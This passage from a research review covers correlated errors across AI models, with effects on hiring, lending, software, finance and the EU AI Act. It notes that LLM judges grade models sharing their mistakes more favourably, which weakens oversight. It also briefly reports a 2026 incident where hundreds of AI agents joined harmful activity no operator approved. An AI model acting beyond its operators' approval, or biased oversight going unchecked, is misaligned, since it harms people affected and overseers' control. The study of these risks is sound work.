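The main disagreement about exclusion is over whether the number of good outcomes is fixed. If five employers each hire everyone who reaches a set pass mark, independent tools give a wrongly rejected applicant more chances, and more people get jobs in total. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* objects that this comparison assumes there are more jobs when the tools are independent, which seems unlikely in a real labour market. The objection is strong for hiring and college admissions but, as Peng and Garg acknowledge, much weaker where success is not rationed. A bank can lend to everyone it considers safe, and one patient's correct diagnosis does not prevent another's. If many hospitals use a diagnostic model with the same fault, they can all fail the same patients without any other patient benefiting.

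Scholars also disagree about what applicants lose. Creel has argued in later work that people need a chance of human consideration. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* replies that being considered is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. The pymetrics data cannot settle this because they record who passed the screening, not who eventually found work.

The effect of sharing an algorithm on social groups depends on the biases of the available algorithms. If every algorithm ranked all the members of some group at the bottom, sharing one would certainly exclude a whole group. If none did, sharing one could never exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still could, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Firms' evaluations can also be more correlated for one group than for another. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that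 such differences may increase inequality, even though more correlation overall makes the outcome more efficient for applicants. Peng and Garg cite earlier work in which the group with less correlated evaluations was more likely to find places.

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate on a hiring platform, the platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far. Separate groups that did not share information were more likely than one group that shared everything to produce enough evidence to identify the better option.

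A shared algorithm could also combine many independent judgements. In another simulation by Hedden and Raghavan, with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all their independent scores hired slightly better people than firms that each used its own score. Both did better than firms that shared one ordinary score. But someone would have to pay to collect all those judgements, and the firms would still all reject the same people.

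### Training predictors that fail on different people

Developers might try to reduce shared errors by training several models that are all accurate but make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this is possible with a single dataset. The models make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an applicant is qualified, and the aim is to make it unlikely that they are all wrong about the same person.

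Some shared errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose a group makes up 1% of applicants, and its qualified members look unlike other qualified people. A dataset of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing nobody from this group (0.99¹⁰⁰). Every model trained on that dataset may then reject the group's qualified members, however many models the developer trains. With 300 examples the chance falls to 5%, and with 500 to under 1%. To reduce the chance that all the models fail on a particular person to γ, a developer may need to multiply the amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases no learning method can avoid this increase.

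Other errors come from random choices in training, which are controlled by a number called the seed. Retraining on the same data with a new seed can correct these errors. Cohen and colleagues show that this works reliably if the training method is pointwise replicable. This means that, for any given person, training with the same seed on two different samples of data gives the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ. If ρ is small, the answer depends mostly on the seed, so each new seed gives a nearly independent chance of being right.

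Let q be the chance that one training run gets a particular person wrong. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k runs with different seeds all get that person wrong is at most:

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 10%, ρ = 1% and five models, this is 0.3⁵, or about once in 400 cases. The earlier figures were once in 100,000 for five independent tools and once in 10 for one shared tool. But with these values the guarantee covers only 90% of possible datasets, and the models could all fail together on the rest.

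Replicable training also needs a lot of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or more. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler method of collecting k times as much data and training each model on a separate part, unless a developer needs replicability for other reasons. The chance that all k models fail on the same person is then qᵏ, as with independent tools.

Both methods require someone to coordinate the training, but competing firms that each buy the most accurate model have little reason to coordinate. The theorems also do not cover models that share a pre-trained component, a case Cohen and colleagues leave to future work. This is a serious limitation for products built on general-purpose models.

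### How much depends on correlation

Kleinberg and Raghavan, like Peng and Garg, compare a shared ranking with fully independent ones in their models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* calls full independence implausible. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and different algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

In the example with Maya, suppose the algorithm ranks her last only 19% of the time. Firms that share it miss her 19% of the time, compared with 17.5% if they use independent evaluators. Now suppose the two evaluators produce one common ranking in some fraction of cases and judge independently in the rest. If the evaluators always shared a ranking, the firms would miss her 20% of the time. The evaluators do worse than the algorithm once they share a ranking in more than 60% of cases. This threshold can be calculated for a given formal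 model, but finding out which side of it real AI models fall on requires testing them on the same cases.

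## Experiments measuring whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure outcome homogenization, which occurs when the same people get the same bad outcome from many decision-makers more often than chance would produce. The measure is a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

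The denominator of H is the share of people whom every system would fail if the failures were independent. Suppose three lenders use tools that wrongly refuse 10%, 20% and 25% of reliable borrowers. If the errors were independent, all three tools would refuse 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5% of these borrowers, or 5 in 1,000. If all three actually refuse the same 40 in 1,000, H is 40 / 5 = 8. A value of 1 would mean that the tools fail together no more often than chance predicts.

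The highest possible value of H depends on the systems' accuracy, which can make comparisons misleading. Two identical systems that fail on half of all cases have an H of 2 (0.5 / 0.25), while two that fail on 1% have an H of 100. H therefore works best for comparing groups of systems with similar error rates.

### Shared data and shared foundation models

Bommasani and colleagues used H to test whether systems with common components fail the same people. They trained several models to predict different facts about people in a US census survey, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Across this and two other datasets, models that shared a sample generally failed together more often than models with separate samples, though average error rates were almost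 identical. In some runs, models that shared a sample failed together equally often or less often.

The effect appeared mainly for individuals. For racial groups, H stayed close to 1, so an audit of group averages could miss people whom every model fails.

Tests of whether sharing a foundation model makes models fail together gave mixed results. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some on top of CLIP, a general-purpose image model. They expected the CLIP-based models to fail together more, but the models trained from scratch did. They guessed that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Models that left CLIP unchanged and trained only a final layer failed together more than models that adjusted all of CLIP's parameters, and an experiment on text found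 the same difference. A shared component is therefore a reason to test whether models fail together, but does not prove that they do.

### The same wrong answer

Peng and Garg, who had compared shared and independent scores in theory, joined Elliot Kim and Avi Garg to test real language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* draws on answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

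| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

The chance rates differ because Helm's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten.

The 60% figure applies only to cases where both models have failed, so it is not the probability that two models fail together. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview someone, two wrong answers are always the same, so all that matters is how often both models are wrong about the same person.

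The researchers then looked for features that predict agreement. On Helm, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5 points, bringing it to nearly 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared base architecture added 8. In both datasets, more accurate models agreed more even when they came from different companies.

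Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. A firm that bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the suppliers' names.

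### Why more accurate models agree more

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

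For example, two models might each be right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If they are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and they choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 86%, CAPA is 4.7 / 18.7, or 0.25. Independent models score 0. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

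Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. They checked whether harder questions explained the trend, but similarity was only slightly higher on those questions.

Better models can agree more often when both are wrong and still make fewer shared errors in total. Two weak models might both be wrong on 20 questions in 100 and give the same wrong answer on 10 of them. Two strong models might both be wrong on 5 and give the same wrong answer on 4. Agreement has risen from 50% to 80%, but the number of shared errors has fallen from 10 to 4. The higher agreement does make a second opinion less useful when the first is wrong.

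Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

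Part of the trend could come from the tests themselves. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the true answer, and the scoring will record a shared mistake. Suppose 2% of the answers in a four-option test are wrong, and two models make completely independent errors:

| True accuracy of both models | Questions scored wrong for both | Same "wrong" answer on those |
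|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.2% | 35% |
| 80% | 5.7% | 46% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 68% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 87% |

If the answer key were perfect, every value in the last column would be 33%. Answer-key errors at this rate are too rare to explain 60% agreement among models of middling accuracy, but they could explain some of the rise. Misleading options have a similar effect, since a capable model may rule out the implausible options and choose the plausible wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges this limit for both its own measure and CAPA. When models choose the same misleading option, they do share an error, but people might well share it too.

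The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that the same models tend to miss, as expected if those models lacked the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali counted an answer as right only if the model chose it in every ordering of the options, little pattern beyond general skill remained. This result is evidence against large shared gaps in particular areas of knowledge, at least in this test, but it does not contradict the finding that pairs of models choose the same wrong options.

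### A simulated job market

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also simulated hiring with 60 real résumés, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. Every firm used a model to score the résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen its quarter independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

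The gap shows that different models rank applicants similarly, but it is weak evidence that the rankings are wrong. Every firm had the same job to fill, so 20 perfect models would all pick the same 15 people and reject the other 75%. Some of the applicants whom all 20 models rejected may therefore have been unsuitable.

Comparing models' ratings of 450 pairs of résumés and jobs with human ratings measures error more directly. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But one person's unusual rating can make every model appear to deviate in the same direction, so the true correlation between the models' errors is probably lower.

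When each firm had one job and applicants could choose among offers, the results followed Peng and Garg's theory. With one shared model, the people who got jobs liked them better, but the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random. Firms hired the best people most reliably when they all drew on a pool of five recent models, each from a different company. These models agreed with one another more than a random mix did, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

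### Similar writing, forecasts and estimates

Multiple-choice tests cover little of what people do with language models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

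Jiang and colleagues note for comparison that answers to unrelated requests have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, since any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remained.

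Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a baseline, it is unclear whether the models' answers are more alike than people's would be. The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In new data from 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but people have also made that comparison since Heraclitus. A common metaphor also isn't a mistake, so these results are evidence of uniformity but only indirect evidence of correlated failure.

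In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for all the models. Suppose half the outcomes are "yes" and two people independently pick each forecast at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. The variance is 1/12 for the forecasts and 1/4 for the outcomes, so the correlation between the two people's errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. The models forecast better than random guessers, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them, but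 a large part of Spiro's correlation must come from subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast.

Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but almost entirely because both moved towards the truth. The remaining effect was small and not statistically significant, though the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus users may also be the people least likely to copy a model, because they are unusually skilled forecasters, with errors well below those of the best model.

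*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence by using Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. These have no answer options, so models cannot agree just because they favor the same letter or fall for the same misleading choice. Single estimates from different small models had errors with a correlation of 0.59. Averaging N estimates with correlation r is equivalent to averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, so 30 estimates with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.65. Very large quantities can throw off all the models in the same direction, but after the researchers removed that trend, the correlation between models' average errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

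### Programs with the same bug

Engineers have long hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programmers and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, 48 of which passed an initial screening of 200 tests.

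The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by different agents.

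Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removes failures like these, which no other program shares, and leaves the shared ones. If 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, 31% of the possible trios would contain at least two of them, and the average trio would fail 131 times, almost exactly the measured result. In the experiment, 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times.

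In this experiment, one reliable agent offered better protection than diversity. All 11 of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the screening ran without failure, so a customer who used only Codex would have done better than the average voting trio. But the customer would have needed to know in advance which agent to pick, and the experiment covers only one programming task.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs written by different models achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups of programs written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

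### Choosing models that fail differently

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared errors without a set of marked questions. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured how well pairs of answers compress together. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space in one file than in two. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x and C(xy) is the size of both texts together, the distance between them is:

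(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Two texts that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together have a distance of 0.6. If they compressed to 850 bytes together, the distance would be 0.9.

This distance also reflects the answers' length and mix of characters, which turned out to be misleading. Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of every answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the new distances predicted. The remainder depends on the order and structure of the writing.

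They then tested the same models on ten families of benchmarks. Pairs of models with a greater distance between them gave the same wrong answer less often, after adjustment for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation between distance and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22. It was negative on all ten families but clearly different from zero on only four. With better measures of similarity in meaning, the average correlation weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13.

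Tieman and Markou estimated the chance level for each pair from the wrong answers of the other 36 models, to allow for misleading options. If most models fall for the same option, two models that both choose it don't count as unusually similar. This is sensible for comparing pairs, but it subtracts the mistakes that nearly all models make, which would do the most widespread damage if firms everywhere used such models.

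Tieman and Markou tested whether the measure could pick better groups of models. From the 501,942 possible groups of five among the 38 models, they took the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally accurate groups. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others, a reduction of about a tenth. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions, and at the same rate of answering they made no fewer mistakes.

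The gain was modest, and about nine in ten of the wrong answers remained. One reason may be that the available models are too similar to offer much choice, as Tieman and Markou suggest. An auditor could still use the method to look for pairs of models that are likely to fail together, since it requires only samples of each model's writing.

### From test questions to real decisions

Many of these results come from models that are no longer among the best. The newest models in the simulated job market date from 2024, and Spiro used models of about the same age. Tieman and Markou tested newer ones and still found shared errors, but on several of their benchmarks the stronger models made too few errors to compare well. It is therefore uncertain whether agreement keeps rising with accuracy among today's best models. Harder questions with reliable answer keys would help.

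Real use also differs from a test in which every model gets the same question in the same words. Two hospitals might give the same model different instructions and patient records, which could make its errors less alike. If they buy the same product and keep the same default settings, they could share more errors than a comparison of different models would suggest. In the study of Fermi estimates, the correlation was 0.91 between repeated estimates from one model and 0.59 between different models, so changing supplier reduces the correlation but does not remove it.

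A shared error does harm only if someone acts on it. If a doctor catches a wrong diagnosis, the patient may be fine no matter how many models made the same mistake. Patients can also be harmed when every model misses their illness, even if each suggests a different wrong disease. A count of identical wrong answers would leave those cases out.

Most of the experiments also don't compare the models with the people they might replace. Human programmers made correlated errors in 1986, and recruiters share prejudices. If a bank replaces loan officers who all distrust the same kind of borrower with a model that has the same bias, correlated failure may not increase. To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, researchers would need to give the same cases to people and models and compare how often each group fails together.

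## Shared AI dependence and simultaneous failure in deployed systems

Because companies sell access to their AI services, researchers can send several services the same inputs and see where they all fail. An earlier audit tested services this way every year from 2020 to 2022, and *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used its records to count shared failures. The audit covered three tasks, with three services for each. Services from Google, Amazon and Baidu classified text as positive or negative, those from Google, Microsoft and Face++ identified emotions in photographs of faces, and those from Google, Microsoft and IBM recognised spoken commands. The inputs came from eleven standard datasets, not from customers.

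All three services failed together on 0.2% to 18.1% of cases, depending on the dataset. The last column of the table gives the rate expected if their errors were independent.

| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three services | All three failed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW | Emotions in faces | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
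| WAIMAI | Positive or negative text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative text | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| AMNIST | Spoken commands | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

On many of the datasets, both of the other services also failed on about half of the cases that the most accurate service got wrong. In those cases, a user could not have got a correct result by switching to either of them.

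The services improved over the three years, but mostly on cases where a customer could already get the right answer from another service. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by about 2.5 percentage points. Baidu and Google had both misjudged 36.7% of the texts that Amazon got wrong in 2020, but these shared errors made up only 11.6% (78 texts) of the ones Amazon corrected. Amazon also began to misjudge 78 other texts that Baidu and Google got wrong, so the number that all three misjudged did not fall. Across all the improvements in the audit, both other services had failed on about 10% of the corrected cases, compared with 27% of the cases the improving services could have corrected.

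This pattern could arise because some cases are harder than others. Toups and colleagues found that independent errors would fit the data if about a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider quite extreme. In one set of faces, ten people had labelled each image. The services failed together more often on faces the labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers read the same way. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared training data or components contributed, because the companies disclose too little. They argue that the cause makes no difference to a person whom every service fails. The cause does affect the remedy, because buying from a wider range of suppliers won't help much with a recording that is mostly noise.

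One study compared AI models with people, which most of the experiments on language models don't do. Two AI models and two board-certified dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, and their answers were checked against biopsies. Both pairs were right together or wrong together more often than chance would produce, the dermatologists more so than the models. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have, but on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. The study included only two of each, so it is weak evidence about doctors and models in general, but it shows that switching from people to AI can reduce correlated failure overall while still concentrating it on one group.

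The later study of pymetrics' hiring tools followed real applicants, but its data also end in 2022. Both audits therefore cover narrow tools that predate the spread of products built on general-purpose models.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a well-measured case of common exposure in computing, though it did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows so that it can catch attacks early. When the software crashed, Windows crashed with it. Microsoft estimated that this happened on 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

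CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but most machines that had already crashed could not run long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, puts the losses at about $5.4 billion and notes that Canadian supervisors use the outage as a case study in dependence on shared suppliers.

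Like the five banks that held the same bonds, the airlines and hospitals failed together without bringing one another down.

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can likewise change it for every customer at once. Recovery might be easier than it was for CrowdStrike, because the company could restore the earlier version without touching its customers' machines. But a fault in a model's judgements could go unnoticed for far longer than a computer that won't start. So although the CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can stop thousands of organisations, it is a poor basis for estimating how long a shared AI error would last.

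### What supervisors have measured in finance

Cecchetti and colleagues list, in order of importance, eleven features of AI that could worsen systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by the concentration of suppliers and "model uniformity", their term for many institutions using similar models. They see this uniformity as an existing form of herding that AI may make worse. Risk managers already learn the same theory from the same textbooks and aim for the same best practice, and the top four suppliers of financial risk-management systems have more than half the market.

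The evidence cited on concentration among AI suppliers is thinner. One estimate, from a blog, puts ChatGPT's share of generative AI subscriptions at over 60%, but it does not show what banks use. Combined market shares are also a poor measure of how often customers depend on the same supplier. If four suppliers split half a market evenly, two random customers both use the same one of the four about 6% of the time (4 × 0.125²), compared with 36% (0.6²) for a single supplier with 60% of the market.

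More firms are using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. A European Central Bank paper of November 2026 draws on these figures, and EconoTimes summarises the paper in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. In US surveys, finance was among the sectors with greater use. Randall reports that Canadian supervisors found the share of financial institutions using AI rose from about 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023. The European Central Bank's researchers warn against comparing the surveys directly because their definitions and questions differ.

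A bigger limitation is that these figures count firms that use AI but don't show how many use the same model. The 20% could all depend on one supplier or be spread over hundreds. Sorting firms by what they use AI for would not solve this. European Central Bank researchers point out that institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks. One bank might use a model to detect fraud while another uses it to assess borrowers, and a flaw in the model could harm both.

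The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for cross-border risks, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage in tracking AI. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the Board named dependence on outside suppliers and correlation in markets among the hardest risks to monitor, partly because data are scarce.

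In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI in simulated financial decisions. Programs that used Q-learning, which learns the most rewarding action by trial and error, coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. If real systems behave the same way, the danger of everyone selling at once depends on the type of AI as well as on how many institutions use it. But no bank or depositor took part, so the results are evidence only about the programs, not about markets.

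### From one model to many banks

Andrew Bailey, who is governor of the Bank of England and also chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, in his August 2026 *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). His most immediate concern was that these models could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and larger. He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

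The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) connects the two meanings of systemic risk. It describes how a danger that starts with one model's capabilities could grow because many firms depend on the same technology. The Board adopted the warning in June and published it on 7 July, after raising its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe".

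The chain begins when a model finds a flaw in a piece of software and writes an exploit, a tool that uses the flaw to break in. Models can do this in tests. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model the same testers had tried before had finished. In a letter to the MP Meg Hillier, the governor of the Bank of England also claimed only what frontier AI had demonstrated in testing environments. Success in a test may overstate what a model could do against a bank, which has staff who watch for intruders and can respond.

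An attacker then needs access to such a model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and the European Systemic Risk Board notes that several developers doubt whether their next models will be safe to release without restrictions. The Board still thinks attackers are likely to get comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft or open release, or by developing their own.

An exploit used to break into one bank may work at almost every other bank if the flaw is in a major operating system, a cloud service or a widely used open-source component. It works only at the first bank if the flaw is in a program that bank wrote for itself. The banks' common exposure here is to ordinary software, so a bank that had never used AI could be among the victims.

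The speed of frontier models makes it harder for the banks to protect themselves. When security researchers find a flaw, they often give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish. Human experts used to need days or weeks to write an exploit, and the European Systemic Risk Board estimates that frontier models need minutes or hours. Banks have to test each repair, or patch, before they install it. Suppose a bank can test 20 critical patches a month and usually receives 15. If the models find so many flaws that 60 patches arrive in one month, 40 will still be untested at the end of it. Every bank with the same software would have to choose, in the same month, between leaving those flaws open and installing untested patches that might break its own systems, much as CrowdStrike's update broke its customers' computers.

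There is some evidence for this stage. Martin reported on 1 September 2026 that Microsoft and other companies had been issuing more patches, but no one had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws.

Even successful attacks on many banks would be a systemic failure only if they disrupted the financial system as a whole. Banks depend on one another for payments, so trouble at the weakest could spread to the others. A supplier might also shut down a shared service as a precaution, a possibility that UK Finance, the British banking industry's association, raises in its summary of the Bank of England's July 2026 report on financial stability. Such a shutdown would stop many firms from working.

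The most severe scenario comes from the British government's National Risk Register, and Martin also describes it. In this scenario, attackers overwrite the data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure, and repairing the systems could take years. Customers stop trusting their account balances and withdraw their money, causing a bank run. Bailey stresses in his letter that firms need to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", that is, rebuild them on empty machines.

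No one has observed these last stages. According to UK Finance, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its tests of banks' defences. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) includes a hypothetical scenario in an appendix. A bank can use scenarios to check whether its backups work, but they are not evidence of how likely an attack is.

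Frontier models can also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do. The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to benefit more in the short to medium term, because banks have to keep their services running and follow regulations while they adapt, and smaller banks may lack the specialists. This forecast could turn out wrong if software companies use the models to repair the most widely used programs before attackers obtain the models. Relying on AI for defence could also create a new shared weakness, because if most banks search their systems with the same few models, they may all overlook the same flaws.

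Different remedies can break the chain at different points. A Financial Stability Board (2026) press release on the letter lists both safe release of models and resilience among critical suppliers. Developers can act at the start of the chain by controlling who uses a model and testing it for cyber offence, one of the risks that the Code of Practice requires them to assess. These measures would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, which a shared supplier caused without an attacker or an advanced model.

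### Gaps in the record

Few large correlated failures caused by AI have been documented. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, hundreds of AI agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Tieman and Markou cite the incident in warning that many near-identical agents can fail together.

The list may be short because such failures are rare, but it could also be short because AI use is new. Most firms that use AI adopted it recently, and four in five EU firms had not adopted it by 2025, so the past may be a poor guide to a time when most firms rely on it. Shared errors are also easy to miss, since no single employer can see that others have the same ones. The pymetrics study was possible only because one vendor held the results for all the employers.

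There seems to be no systematic record of which organisations depend on which models, and firms may not know which ones they depend on themselves. The European Systemic Risk Board considers it hard for any financial institution to find out where and how it uses AI, since the models may be in customer services, internal agents, business processes or connections to other companies. Cecchetti and colleagues add that employees may use AI without permission, or inside other software without realising it.

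A register of models and suppliers would show which firms could fail together, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require the firms' decisions on the same people or cases and evidence of which decisions were wrong, and competing firms have little reason to share either.

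## What the text of the AI Act requires for a risk to count as systemic

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk determines whether providers have to look for failures that many firms share. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

A risk must meet all three conditions. The word "or" appears only in the market condition, so wide reach can substitute for evidence of harm but not for the link to high-impact capabilities. That link matters most in deciding which risks count, and it is the least clearly worded of the three.

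### What "specific" means

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read "specific". If the word refers to the type of risk, a risk counts as systemic only if less advanced models do not pose it at all. This would exclude many risks, because older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism.

If "specific" refers to the level of risk, a type of risk that many models pose can still count as systemic, provided it is markedly greater in the most advanced ones. The broadest reading covers any risk that comes from capabilities the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too. Writing text is one such capability, so invented facts and large-scale discrimination could both count under this reading.

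| Reading of "specific" | Help with a biological weapon | Biased sorting of CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Type: less advanced models do not pose the risk | Excluded if older models give any help | Excluded |
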